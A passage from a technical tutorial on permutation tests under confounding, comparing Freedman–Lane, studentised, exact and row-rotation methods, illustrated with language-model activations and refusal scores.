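| ter Braak | Residuals of the scores after fitting activations and confounds | Activations and confounds | An extreme outlier in a confound combined with very non-normal errors |

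In the same dataset, Manly's statistics had a correlation of 0.854 with the exact test's, and ter Braak's had a correlation of 0.666. Both schemes are better than these correlations imply, because a p-value depends only on the distribution of the shuffled statistics. Anderson and Robinson proved that in large samples this distribution, and therefore the power, is the same for all three. Ter Braak's correlation is low partly because the simulated data contain a strong real effect. Anderson and Robinson's formula for this correlation is √(1 − r²), where r is the observed partial correlation, so with no real effect it would be close to 1.

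Smith's scheme differs from Freedman–Lane only in which side the researcher shuffles and residualises again. With one behaviour score and 8,192 activation dimensions, Freedman–Lane takes less compute, because each shuffle requires refitting the confounds to one column instead of 8,192.

### Simulated error rates

Anderson and Robinson tested Freedman–Lane in the nine settings where they had found false positive rates of up to 61% for Kennedy's method. Freedman–Lane's rates were between 4.7% and 5.3%, which is within simulation noise of 5%.

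Winkler and colleagues covered a wider range of data in the 768 scenarios they used to test Kennedy's method. The variables were continuous or categorical, and the errors were normal, uniform, exponential or very skewed Weibull. Each scenario had 1,000 simulated datasets, with up to 1,000 shuffles per dataset. Of the methods they compared, Freedman–Lane and Smith most often had error rates compatible with 5%. At worst, their error rates were conservative or slightly above 5%, and both methods had about as much power as the others.

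With 1,000 datasets, a single scenario can't distinguish a true rate of 5% from one of 4% or 6%. The simulations also had only one confound plus an intercept, so they provide little evidence about a list of 16. Lei and Bickel (2019) ran a comparison with longer lists in *An Assumption-Free Exact Test For Fixed-Design Linear Models With Exchangeable Errors*. With 1,000 observations and 25 to 40 covariates, Freedman–Lane appeared valid for both normal and Cauchy errors. No theory guarantees this for errors as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy, a distribution whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

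The ordinary t-test is exact when errors are normal with equal variance, and Anderson and Robinson found it noticeably inaccurate only when errors were extremely skewed. For one activation dimension and one score, Freedman–Lane will usually agree with it. Shuffling is more useful for multiple testing, an advantage Hemerik points out. The researcher can apply each shuffle to all 8,192 dimensions at once and record the largest absolute t-statistic. Any dimension whose real absolute t-statistic exceeds 95% of those maxima is significant after correction for all 8,192 tests. When the dimensions are strongly correlated, this threshold can be much less strict than Bonferroni's.

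### Where it breaks down

Freedman–Lane has only an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that its false positive rate approaches 5% as the number of prompts grows while the list of confounds stays the same. Many confounds, high-leverage prompts and unequal error variance could each move the rate away from 5%, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

With many confounds, each residual is a mixture of the errors of many prompts. This does no harm if the errors are normal, since their mixture is also normal, but a mixture of heavy-tailed errors no longer resembles the original errors. Wen, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Residual Permutation Test for High-Dimensional Regression Coefficient Testing*, measured the effect on the ordinary F-test with 300 observations and 100 confounds. A nominal 1% test rejected 2.4% of the time when all the variables were Cauchy and 1.0% when they were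 normal. The simulation did not include Freedman–Lane, which takes its cutoff from shuffled residuals instead of an F table, so its false-positive rate could be lower or higher. Once there are as many independent confounds as prompts, least squares leaves no residuals to shuffle, and the test needs a penalised fit such as the one Hemerik and colleagues propose.

A high-leverage prompt has such unusual confound values that the fitted line passes close to its score. An example is a single prompt of 20,000 tokens among prompts of a few hundred. Its residual is close to zero whatever its error, so that residual isn't interchangeable with the others. The proofs exclude such extreme cases, but Anderson and Robinson report that an extreme outlier in a confound destabilises Manly's scheme without adversely affecting Freedman–Lane. A plausible reason is that the second fit again passes close to the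 unusual prompt and absorbs whatever residual the shuffle put there.

Unequal error variance is the most serious of the three, and collecting more prompts doesn't help. DiCiccio and Romano (2015), in *Robust Permutation Tests For Correlation And Regression Coefficients*, analyse two variables that are uncorrelated but not independent. In large samples, √N times the shuffled correlation has variance 1, but √N times the real correlation has variance

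τ² = E[x²y²] / (E[x²] E[y²])

where x and y are the two variables with their means subtracted. They show that τ² can be anything from zero to infinity. A nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of about 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/τ)]. With a fixed list of confounds, the same formula applies to the two sets of residuals.

Refusal scores can easily produce this problem. Suppose half the prompts use a format where the model refuses 2% of the time, and the other half use one where it refuses 50% of the time. Within each format, refusal is unrelated to the activations. A yes/no score with refusal rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the scores vary much more in the 50% format. If the activation dimension also has four times as much variance in that format, τ² is about 1.5 and the test rejects about 11% of the time, even with format among the confounds. If it instead has four times as much variance in the 2%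 format, τ² is about 0.49 and the test rejects about 0.5% of the time.

In a more extreme case, the activation dimension is normally distributed and the standard deviation of the errors is proportional to the activation's distance from its mean. Then τ² is 3 and the false positive rate is about 26%. The sign of a significant result also becomes unreliable, because the test would give a significant positive result about 13% of the time even if the true correlation were very slightly negative.

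### The studentised version

DiCiccio and Romano fix this by dividing the correlation by an estimate of τ, and they recompute that estimate after every shuffle. This is called studentising. For residuals e_x and e_y, the studentised statistic simplifies to

S = Σ e_x e_y / √(Σ e_x² e_y²)

with both sums running over the prompts. In the real order, the estimate of τ² reflects how the two variances go together, so in the first refusal example it shrinks the correlation by a factor of about 1.2. A shuffle breaks up that pattern, and the estimate is then close to 1. Both the real and the shuffled statistics end up with an approximately standard normal distribution.

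The review *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that, without confounds, the studentised test is exact if the two variables are independent and asymptotically valid if they are merely uncorrelated. DiCiccio and Romano extend the method to regression coefficients and partial correlations, partly through a modified Freedman–Lane procedure. With confounds, the test is only asymptotically valid. Studentising loses almost no power in large samples, since for normal data the test for a plain correlation has the highest attainable power against small effects.

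*A Robust Permutation Test for Subvector Inference in Linear Regressions* (D'Haultfœuille and Tuvaandorj, 2022) reports simulations with strongly unequal error variances. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary F-test rejected a true null hypothesis 62.8% of the time on average. The rate fell to 11.2% with HC3, a common robust correction to the standard errors, and to 5.7% with DiCiccio and Romano's partial correlation test. The paper does not report results for Freedman–Lane with an ordinary F-statistic, but it should do about as badly as the F-test, because the two have nearly the same cutoff in large samples.

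The test can also flip the signs of randomly chosen residuals instead of shuffling them. Each residual stays with its own prompt, so prompts with noisy scores remain noisy. Winkler and colleagues note that this requires independent errors with symmetric distributions. A yes/no refusal score has symmetric errors only where the model refuses half the time, so sign-flipping suits graded scores better.

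### Tests that are valid at any sample size

Since 2019, statisticians have developed permutation tests with guarantees on the false positive rate for any number of prompts and any distribution of errors, provided the errors are exchangeable. However, these tests either need many prompts or lose power.

Lei and Bickel's cyclic permutation test avoids estimating the confound coefficients. For a 5% test, it uses 20 sets of weights, with one weight per prompt in each set. Every set contains the same list of weights, shifted along by a further twentieth of the prompts each time. The researcher chooses the list so that each confound has the same weighted sum in all 20 sets, then uses each set to compute a weighted sum of the behaviour scores. If the activations don't matter, the confounds contribute equally to all 20 sums, and the joint distribution of the errors' contributions doesn't change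 when the sets rotate. The sum from the unshifted list is then equally likely to have any rank, so it is the furthest of the 20 from their median exactly 5% of the time. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when this happens.

Suitable weights always exist if N/p ≥ 1/α − 1, where N is the number of prompts, α is the significance level and p is the number of covariates, including the activation dimension but not the intercept. The running example has 15 confounds besides the intercept and one activation dimension, so it would need 304 prompts for a 5% test, 1,584 for a 1% test, and about 2.6 million for a Bonferroni correction over 8,192 dimensions. With 1,000 observations and normal errors, Lei and Bickel found that their test was moderately less powerful than the t-test, and that the gap shrank as the number of observations per covariate grew. With Cauchy variables and errors, their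 test was more powerful. Its power depends on the order of the prompts, so they use a search algorithm to find a good order before testing. The smallest possible p-value with 20 sums is 0.05.

The residual permutation test of Wen and colleagues needs far fewer prompts. It is valid whenever the number of confounds is less than half the number of observations. Its main idea is a projection. Under the null hypothesis, the scores are Y = Zγ + ε, and shuffling them gives

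ΠY = ΠZγ + Πε

The shuffled scores contain the effects of shuffled confounds, which fitting Z alone would not remove. Wen and colleagues therefore combine the columns of Z and ΠZ and project the activations, the real scores and the shuffled scores onto the space perpendicular to all of them. This removes both confound terms for any γ and leaves the same projection applied to ε and Πε, which are comparable when the errors are exchangeable. With 16 confound columns, Z and ΠZ have at most 31 distinct columns, because shuffling doesn't change the intercept. That leaves at least 69 of the 100 dimensions, compared with 84 after an ordinary fit.

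Each shuffle has its own projection, so the real data give a different statistic for every shuffle. To guarantee validity, Wen and colleagues compare every shuffled statistic with the smallest of the real ones. They also require the shuffles to form a group, meaning that applying any two in succession gives another shuffle in the set. Using the minimum makes the test conservative, and the minimum tends to fall as shuffles are added, so they recommend a moderate number, on the order of 1/α. They prove that the test can detect effects even when the errors have infinite variance, but their proof assumes more than three observations per confound. The running example has about six, with 100 prompts and 16 columns.

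In 2024, Guan replaced the minimum with separate comparisons. For each shuffle, the researcher removes both Z and ΠZ, then checks whether the real activations or the shuffled ones are more strongly associated with the scores. This version can have much more power, but its guarantee is weaker. A nominal 5% test has a false positive rate of at most 10%, so a researcher who wants a guaranteed 5% has to test at 2.5%. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* extends that bound to any group of shuffles. It also constructs data on which a close variant of the test reaches the bound, which shows that the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

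In ordinary data the actual rates are far lower. In the same paper's simulations, with 50,000 runs per setting at a nominal 5%, the false positive rate was between 0.4% and 0.9% with three observations per confound, and between 1.6% and 3.0% with six. Such low rates reduce power. If a test with a true false positive rate of 5% would detect an association 80% of the time, an otherwise identical test with a true rate of 0.5% would detect it only about half the time. The paper's method of choosing the group of shuffles to suit the data recovers some of this power. Under mild assumptions, it gives a bound on missed effects no worse than the bound for random shuffles.

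None of these guarantees covers errors with unequal variances, because such errors are not exchangeable. In the simulation by D'Haultfœuille and Tuvaandorj where the studentised test rejected 5.7% of the time, the cyclic test rejected 52.4%, and its error grew with the sample size. *Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* proposes weighted versions of the cyclic test and of Guan's test for errors that are not exchangeable. The bounds on their false positive rates loosen gradually as the distribution of the errors differs more from that of the reordered errors.

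## Rotating the residuals into fewer, exchangeable rows

Fitting 16 confound columns to 100 prompts leaves residuals that can vary in only 84 directions. An ordinary shuffle moves them out of that space, and Freedman–Lane brings them back by refitting the confounds. A researcher can also describe the residuals with 84 numbers instead of 100 and shuffle those, which keeps them in the space throughout. Huh and Jhun proposed this for regression in 2001, and Winkler and colleagues extended it to canonical correlation analysis in 2020.

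They describe the step as a move to a "lower dimensional basis", which is easy to misread. The step shrinks the table of activations from 100 × 8,192 to 84 × 8,192, removing 16 rows and keeping every activation dimension. Principal component analysis, by contrast, reduces the number of activation dimensions and keeps every row. A researcher who starts with more activation dimensions than prompts will therefore still have more dimensions than rows afterwards.

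The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the residual-forming matrix M = I − ZZ⁺.
2. Find a matrix Q of size N × (N − R) for which QQ′ = M and Q′Q = I, where Q′ is the transpose of Q.
3. Multiply the scores and the activations by Q′. Each side now has N − R rows.
4. Compute the statistic on the new rows, without subtracting averages or adding an intercept.
5. Shuffle the new rows of one side many times, recompute the statistic each time, and compute the p-value as before.

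Q comes from an eigendecomposition of M. M has two distinct eigenvalues, 1 (repeated N − R times) and 0 (repeated R times), and the eigenvectors for eigenvalue 1 are the columns of Q. Winkler and colleagues' pseudo-code keeps every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is positive. Rounding can turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive number, so it's safer to keep the N − R eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

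Step 3 gives the same result on the raw data as on residuals, because Q′M = Q′QQ′ = Q′. The rotation changes the shuffled values of the statistic but not its real value. The dot product of the two rotated variables, x′QQ′y = x′My, equals that of the ordinary residuals, so the partial correlation, the share of variance explained and the canonical correlations all keep their values. Kherad Pajouh and Renaud (2010) prove the same for the F-statistic in *An exact permutation method for testing any effect*.

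The warning in step 4 matters because most correlation functions subtract the mean automatically. Q has already removed the intercept, and the new rows don't generally average to zero, so subtracting their mean removes one dimension too many.

### The four prompts again

The four prompts with lengths 1 to 4 have two confound columns, an intercept and length, so Q has two columns:

q₁ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

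q₂ = (1, −3, 3, −1)/√20

Both sum to zero and are uncorrelated with length. They are perpendicular to each other, and the squares in each add up to 1. Multiplying out QQ′ gives the earlier table of covariances. For example, its top-left entry is 1/4 + 1/20 = 0.3.

The residuals 1, −1, −1, 1 become two new rows, 2 and 0. Swapping these gives 0 and 2, and multiplying by Q turns them back into residuals for the four prompts, roughly 0.45, −1.34, 1.34 and −0.45. Like the original residuals, these sum to zero, have no correlation with length, and have squares that add up to 4. The ordinary shuffle of the same residuals produced a correlation with length of 0.45.

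Rotation reduces the number of possible orderings. Four prompts have 24 orderings, but two rows have only two, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Frossard and Renaud (2021), in *Permutation Tests for Regression, ANOVA, and Comparison of Signals*, which documents the R package permuco, warn that there may be too few orderings when N − R is 7 or less. With 84 rows, this is not a concern.

### What the rotation guarantees

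Suppose the activations don't matter, so that Y = Zγ + ε. Since QQ′Z = MZ = 0, multiplying by Q′ shows that Q′Z = 0 too. The new rows of the scores are then Q′Y = Q′ε, whatever the confound coefficients γ are. If the errors are uncorrelated with variance σ², the new rows have covariance

Q′(σ²I)Q = σ²Q′Q = σ²I

Unlike ordinary residuals, the new rows are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the errors are also Gaussian, uncorrelated rows are independent. The rows then all come from the same normal distribution, so they are exchangeable and the test is exact for any number of prompts.

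For other errors the argument stops at the covariance. In the four-prompt example, the errors in the new rows are

(ε₁ − ε₂ − ε₃ + ε₄)/2 and (ε₁ − 3ε₂ + 3ε₃ − ε₄)/√20

The second new error is mostly a contrast between the two middle prompts, while the first weights all four equally. If the original errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the second new error keeps 41% of their excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight), while the first keeps 25%. The two also aren't independent, since one huge value of ε₂ makes both large.

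Kherad Pajouh and Renaud prove more generally that if the errors are exchangeable, the new rows are exchangeable "up to the second moment", and that the new rows are fully exchangeable if the errors are spherical, meaning that no rotation changes their joint distribution. Independent errors are spherical only if they are normal.

Wen and colleagues call this the naive residual permutation test and prove that it needs normal noise in only one of the two variables. If an activation dimension is a linear function of the confounds plus independent normal noise, the behaviour scores can have any distribution. This helps with yes/no refusal scores, provided the activation dimension is close to normal after the confounds are removed.

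### Huh–Jhun and Theil

Because the eigenvalue 1 repeats, its eigenvectors are not unique. Multiplying a valid Q on the right by an orthogonal matrix gives another valid Q, with the new rows rotated or reflected among themselves. The Huh–Jhun method works with any valid Q. Each new row can be a weighted sum of all 100 prompts, and no row belongs to a particular prompt.

Theil's method, which dates from a 1965 paper on regression residuals, ties every new row to one prompt. The researcher picks R prompts to drop and writes S for the identity matrix without the corresponding rows. Then

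Q = MS′(SMS′)^(−1/2)

where the exponent stands for the inverse of the matrix square root. The new rows of the scores are unbiased estimates of the true errors of the prompts that remain.

If the researcher drops the shortest and the longest of the four prompts, SMS′ is the middle block of the covariance table, with 0.7 on the diagonal and −0.2 off it. The columns of Q come out as

(−0.51, 0.83, −0.12, −0.20) and (−0.20, −0.12, 0.83, −0.51)

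The first new row is mainly the second prompt, and the second new row is mainly the third. Each new row is also strongly linked to one prompt in larger samples. A new row's weight on its own prompt averages at least (N − 2R)/(N − R), which is 0.81 out of a possible 1 in the running example.

The data from a "dropped" prompt still enter through M. The real statistic is the same whichever prompts the researcher drops. The only constraint is that the confound values of the dropped prompts must form a matrix of full rank. When the confounds are indicators for format, the researcher must drop at least one prompt from every format, even if a format contains only one.

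Winkler and colleagues suggest dropping observations that have few or no counterparts in the sample, since they contribute little to a permutation test. They recommend Theil's method for grouped data, where the Huh–Jhun rows would blend prompts from different groups. Otherwise they prefer Huh–Jhun, because it doesn't require the researcher to choose which observations to drop. However, Huh–Jhun still involves a choice of eigenbasis, which the software makes without telling the user.

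### The p-value can depend on Q

Both matrices satisfy the two conditions in step 2. The first Q turned the residuals 1, −1, −1, 1 into 2 and 0, while Theil's Q turns them into −1.41 and −1.41. Swapping two equal numbers changes nothing, so every shuffled statistic equals the real one and p is 1, whatever the activations are.

Kherad Pajouh and Renaud describe this failure for any sample size. If Q turns the tested variable into a column of equal numbers, shuffling cannot change the statistic. If Q turns it into a column with one non-zero number and zeros elsewhere, the statistic can take only N − R different values. They advise choosing a Q for which the rotated variable has positive and negative entries that are all different, and checking this before running the test.

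With 84 rows and a randomly oriented Q, the p-value depends only slightly on the choice of Q. For one activation dimension and a two-sided test, a correlation right at the 5% threshold would usually get a p-value between about 0.045 and 0.055. This range is a derived approximation for data without extreme values. By comparison, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of 0.007 when estimated from only 1,000 shuffles.

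Frossard and Renaud compare two R packages that construct Q differently, using data on the hospital costs of 176 emergency patients. The p-values for the effect of sex were 0.0736 and 0.0724. They attribute the difference to the choice of Q, but with 5,000 shuffles per package, random variation in the shuffles could easily produce a gap that small.

Even when the p-value depends only slightly on Q, a researcher who tries twenty versions of Q and reports the lowest p-value no longer has a valid test. Fixing Q before computing any p-value avoids this problem. For Huh–Jhun, that means recording the decomposition, the software version and the random seed. The permuco package's `rnd_rotation` argument sets the rotation explicitly. For Theil, it means listing the dropped prompts. While choosing Q, the researcher can look at the activations and confounds, as Kherad Pajouh and Renaud's check requires,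 but not at the behaviour scores.

The shuffle can also be replaced with random rotations of the data, as in Langsrud's *Rotation tests*. Each repetition applies a new random rotation to the 84 new rows, so the starting Q no longer matters. Even two rows have infinitely many possible rotations. The test assumes normal data, but shuffling the rotated rows also requires normality to be exact, so the researcher gives up less by switching than it might seem.

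### False positive rates in simulation

Winkler and colleagues applied both methods to the 100-row datasets where shuffling simple residuals gave 83.85% false positives. The rate fell to 5.10% with Huh–Jhun (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 6.2%) and 4.85% with Theil (4.0% to 5.9%). The second canonical correlation was significant in 0.30% of datasets with Huh–Jhun and 0.35% with Theil, close to the 0.25% expected from a valid stepwise test.

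With 20 confounds plus an intercept and 100 observations, the two methods had false positive rates of 4.8% and 5.0%, compared with 96.6% for simple residuals. Both methods' rates stayed between 4.0% and 6.1% up to 1,000 observations. All the data were normal, so the theory already predicted 5%, and the simulations mainly confirm that the algebra and the code are right.

Non-normal data are a harder test. Winkler and colleagues repeated the 100-row simulation with yes/no variables and with Student t distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom fall. These are the false positive rates for the first canonical correlation at a nominal 5%:

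| Data | No confounds, ordinary shuffle | Confounds removed, Huh–Jhun |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, 20% "yes" | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 4.0% | 14.7% |

Theil's method also had an inflated false positive rate with 2 degrees of freedom, at 10.7% (8.3% to 13.7%). With 4 or more, both methods kept to the nominal level.

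The left column shows that heavy tails cause no problem for an ordinary shuffle when there are no confounds to remove. The failure on the right probably occurs because extreme values sometimes land on the same row in both tables by chance, which produces a high canonical correlation. An ordinary shuffle creates such coincidences as often as the real order does, but rotation spreads each extreme value over many new rows, and shuffling those rows almost never lines up two spread-out patterns. Theil's method spreads most values less, which is consistent with its lower error rate.

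Winkler and colleagues consider such heavy-tailed data rare, since a t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has infinite variance. This is less reassuring for activations, because a few dimensions can take extreme values.

False positives seem less inflated when only one variable is tested. In Wen and colleagues' simulation with Cauchy data, whose tails are heavier still, the rotated test rejected the null hypothesis 1.6% of the time at a nominal 1% level, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary F-test.

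### Different confounds on each side

Sometimes the activations and the scores need different adjustments. A researcher might remove length and format from both, but remove indicators for which judge rated the answer from the scores only. Let Z be the confounds of the scores, with R columns, and W the confounds of the activations, with S columns. Each has its own matrix, Q_Z and Q_W. The rotated scores have N − R rows and the rotated activations have N − S, so their rows no longer match up.

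Winkler and colleagues solve this by shuffling in the small space and then mapping back to N rows:

Q_Z P Q_Z′ Y and Q_W P* Q_W′ X

P and P* are separate shuffles of N − R rows and N − S rows, respectively. Without shuffling, the two expressions reduce to the ordinary residuals. After shuffling, the scores remain free of Z and the activations remain free of W, just as the swapped four-prompt residuals remained uncorrelated with length. If only one side has confounds, the researcher shuffles the other side's N original rows directly.

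In the simulation with two unrelated sets of 15 confounds, this method gave 5.20% false positives with Huh–Jhun and 4.45% with Theil. Simple residuals already worked well there, so the result shows that mapping back is harmless, but not that it corrects excess false positives. Winkler and colleagues expect the method to work for partly overlapping lists too, like the one with the judges, because it works at both extremes. The earlier proof also applies when errors are normal, because the mapped-back scores then have the same distribution as the real residuals.

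### Rotating or refitting

Freedman–Lane's guarantee holds only in large samples, while the rotation's holds at any sample size but depends on normality.

The difference shows up in very small samples. Kherad Pajouh and Renaud compared the rotation with a test that shuffles confounds-only residuals and refits, which is equivalent to Freedman–Lane. They tested the interaction between two yes/no factors, using 5,000 simulated datasets per setting. These are the false positive rates at a nominal 5%:

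| Observations | Errors | Rotation | Refitting | F-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, equal groups | Normal | 4.9% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| 8, equal groups | Exponential | 5.1% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 8, unequal groups | Normal | 4.8% | 7.2% | 4.9% |
| 8, unequal groups | Exponential | 5.6% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| 12, unequal groups | Normal | 5.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 12, unequal groups | Exponential | 5.3% | 12.5% | 10.2% |

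The rotation controlled false positives well even with exponential errors, where no theorem guarantees that it will. With normal errors and 12 observations, it lost little power, detecting a real effect 78% of the time, compared with 80% for the F-test. With exponential errors, it detected the effect 28% of the time, compared with 65% for refitting, but refitting's 12.5% false-positive rate makes that comparison unfair. With 48 observations, every method had a false-positive rate between 4.6% and 5.6%, so these results give little reason to prefer the rotation with 100 prompts.

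The two tests can still disagree on a single dataset. In the hospital data, the interaction between length of stay and type of insurance had a p-value of 0.010 with Huh–Jhun, 0.023 with Freedman–Lane and 0.012 with the ordinary F-test. One dataset can't show which p-value is right. Hospital costs are very skewed, but rotation averages over many patients, which brings the new rows closer to a normal distribution. This may be why the Huh–Jhun p-value is so close to the F-test's.

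Refitting works better than rotation when error variance is unequal. In the earlier refusal example with an 11% false positive rate, the rotated test would do no better than the ordinary Freedman–Lane test. Studentising fixes Freedman–Lane by using the match between noisy scores and variable activations. A Huh–Jhun rotation blends the prompts and mostly erases that match, so studentising the rotated rows would correct very little.

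Freedman–Lane is the better default for one activation dimension, or for thousands tested one at a time. It doesn't require choosing Q, it allows studentising, and it is the default in permuco. The rotation suits canonical correlation analysis and similar statistics with many columns on both sides, where simulations directly support it. The researcher rotates once and then runs ordinary code on the smaller tables. Residualising again after every shuffle should work there too, since it restores the same 84 dimensions, but Winkler and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Neither Freedman–Lane nor the rotation provides a guarantee for a single coefficient when the errors are exchangeable but far from normal. A researcher who needs that guarantee needs the tests of Lei and Bickel or Wen and colleagues.

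## Activations with more dimensions than there are prompts

Row rotation works for activations of any width, because Q depends only on the confounds and the argument for exchangeability involves only the behaviour scores. But the most obvious test statistic, how closely the activations fit the scores, stops working once there are more dimensions than rows.

### When every fit is perfect

Suppose a researcher has 8,192 activation dimensions and 100 prompts, as in Jalal-Kamali's study, plus the 16 confound columns. The researcher removes the confounds from both the activations and the scores, regresses the scores on all 8,192 dimensions, and uses the share of variance explained on those same prompts as the test statistic.

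1. The residualised scores lie in the 84 dimensions that the confounds leave free. The residualised activations lie there too, and with 8,192 columns they almost certainly span the whole space. Some weighted combination of them reproduces the scores exactly, so the regression explains 100% of the variance.
2. A shuffle moves the scores partly out of that space, and the activations can only reproduce the part that stays inside. On average that is 84/99 of the variance, or about 85%, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.
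3. The real statistic therefore beats every shuffled one, and p takes its minimum value, 1/(1 + B), even if the activations are random numbers.

Residualise-then-shuffle has a false positive rate of 100% here, and whenever P ≥ N − R. This happens even if the 16 columns are reduced to an intercept and prompt length. The real fit is still perfect, but almost every shuffle leaves the residuals slightly correlated with length, which makes the fit slightly less than perfect. The rate also climbs well before P reaches N − R. It is about 95% for 80 dimensions, by the same approximation that gave 50% for 60.

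After rotation, the activations span the whole 84-dimensional space that contains the 84 scores, whatever order the scores are in. The activations therefore fit every shuffle perfectly, so every shuffled statistic ties with the real one and p = 1. The test is valid because it never rejects, but it has no power. Freedman–Lane also gives p = 1, because refitting the confounds returns each shuffle to the space where the fit is perfect. Removing the confounds from the scores alone gives the same result, because the raw activations span all 99 dimensions that a shuffle can reach.

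On a computer, rounding error breaks these ties. One shuffle might explain 0.999999999999998 of the variance and the next 0.999999999999999. If the software counts shuffles with values "at least as large" as the real one, rounding error will then determine the p-value. Researchers should treat R² values this close to 1 as ties.

Canonical correlation analysis saturates sooner, because the columns of both tables count toward the limit. Winkler and colleagues assume that the two tables together have no more columns than there are rows. In the running example, the limit after removing the confounds is 84 columns, so with 20 behaviour ratings, having more than 64 activation dimensions forces at least one canonical correlation to equal 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on comparing the representations of different models, reports a related failure without confounds,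 in which one weighted version of the method approaches its maximum score once there are roughly as many dimensions as samples, whether or not the representations are related.

### Statistics that leave room for a difference

Scoring a probe on prompts it was not trained on avoids saturation, and raises problems of its own with confounds. Several statistics computed on all the prompts avoid it too. They share one form:

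T = e_y′ A e_y / (e_y′ e_y)

Here e_y holds the residualised scores, and A is a matrix with one row and one column per prompt, built from the activations alone. The starting point for A is the similarity matrix K = MXX′M, whose entries are the dot products between the residualised activations of each pair of prompts. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern across the prompts, and its eigenvalue κ measures how much of the activations' variation follows that pattern. The statistics differ in how much weight they give each pattern:

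| Statistic | Weight on a pattern with eigenvalue κ | To fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all dimensions | 1 whenever κ > 0 (saturates) | Nothing |
| First k principal components | 1 for the k largest κ, otherwise 0 | k |
| Ridge regression | κ/(κ + λ) | The penalty λ |
| Kernel or similarity statistic | κ | How to measure similarity |

A doesn't depend on the scores, so the researcher computes it once and reuses it for every shuffle. With rotation, A becomes the 84 × 84 matrix Q′AQ, and the researcher no longer needs the 8,192 columns.

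Principal components are the simplest option. Winkler and colleagues compute them after removing the confounds, so that the components don't capture variation in length and format. Computing them from the rotated rows without subtracting averages gives the same components as using ordinary residuals. The number of components, k, has to be chosen from the activations or fixed in advance. Adding components until the fit looks good uses the scores, so a researcher who does this would have to repeat the search in every shuffle.

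Reducing the number of columns can raise power considerably. In Winkler and colleagues' simulations with 100 observations, no confounds and one real shared pattern, keeping 10 components per table instead of all 16 variables in one and 20 in the other raised the detection rate from 42% to 82% with Wilks' lambda, and from 58% to 95% with the largest canonical correlation. They attribute the gain to the components having kept most of the simulated signal. Components of real activations might not, since the directions with the most variance need not be the ones related to refusal. In one encouraging case, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained probes to predict the latitude of places from a model's activations for their names, and cutting Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 components lowered R² on unseen places only from 0.88 to 0.86. With 100 prompts, however, a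 researcher can keep perhaps 10 components.

Ridge regression keeps every direction and shrinks the weak ones. T is then the dot product of the fitted and actual scores. If the penalty λ is zero, the fit is perfect again, and if λ is very large, T gives the same ranking of shuffles as the kernel statistic. The researcher can fix λ without looking at the scores, for example by choosing the value at which the weights κ/(κ + λ) add up to 10. The researcher can also tune λ on the scores and repeat the tuning in every shuffle, as Jalal-Kamali did with a second layer of cross-validation. Tuning λ on the real scores and reusing it for the shuffles gives the real data an unfair advantage.

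With A = K, the statistic is proportional to the sum of squared covariances between the scores and all 8,192 dimensions. If the researcher first divides each residualised dimension by its standard deviation, it becomes the sum of squared partial correlations. The sum suits a weak association spread over many dimensions, while the largest absolute correlation suits one confined to a few. Hemerik and colleagues make the same recommendation for combining tests of several coefficients. Neither statistic requires a joint fit, so neither saturates as least squares does.

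### Effective dimension

Residualise-then-shuffle still inflates false positives for all of these statistics, and counting dimensions as before gives the size of the error. With Gaussian errors and no real association, T averages tr A/(N − R) in the real order and tr A/(N − 1) over all shuffles, where tr A, the trace, is the sum of the weights. The average in the real order is therefore (N − 1)/(N − R) times the average over shuffles, which makes it 18% larger in the running example.

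Whether 18% matters depends on how much T varies from shuffle to shuffle. If A puts nearly all its weight on one pattern, T varies a great deal and the gap is hard to notice. If the weight is spread over many patterns, their contributions average out, T barely varies, and the same gap stands out. The standard deviation of T relative to its mean is approximately √(2/d), where

d = (tr A)² / tr A²

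For the kernel statistic this is (tr K)²/tr K², the effective dimension of the activations. The real average then lies above the shuffled one by about

(R − 1)/(N − R) × √(d/2)

standard deviations, as long as d is small compared with N. The layer's width, P, doesn't appear in the formula. Treating the d patterns as equally weighted gives these approximate false positive rates at a nominal 5%, for 100 prompts and 16 confound columns:

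| Effective dimension d | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 7% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 22% | 50% |

Two layers with 8,192 dimensions each can therefore give very different results. If nearly all the variation follows one direction, d is close to 1 and the shortcut rejects about 7% of the time. If the dimensions are independent with equal variance, d is about 83, close to the maximum of 84. K is then nearly proportional to M, so T takes almost the same value for any residualised scores. In that case the shortcut rejects in almost every dataset, as it does with least squares, and a valid test has very little power.

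Researchers also call d the participation ratio. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) computes it from the covariance matrix of the dimensions instead of the similarity matrix of the prompts. This gives the same result because the two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues up to a constant factor. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the spectrum, ranging from 1 to the full width.

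A wider model doesn't necessarily have a higher participation ratio. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found no increase with model width in the subspaces it measured. Published values are only a rough guide because they depend on the layer, the prompts and the number of examples. *Intention Collapse* (2026) checks its own estimates on subsamples of 25 to 200 examples for this reason. A researcher running the test doesn't need an estimate for the model in general, because the error depends on K for the prompts in the test, after removing the confounds, and the researcher already has that matrix.

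The argument extends to comparisons between two tables, such as the activations of two models on the same prompts. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the dot product of two similarity matrices K and L divided by their sizes. Over all shuffles it averages √(d_K d_L)/(N − 1), where d_K and d_L are the two effective dimensions. If the researcher has removed the same confounds from both tables, unrelated tables average about √(d_K d_L)/(N − R) in the real order. The gap in standard deviations is then

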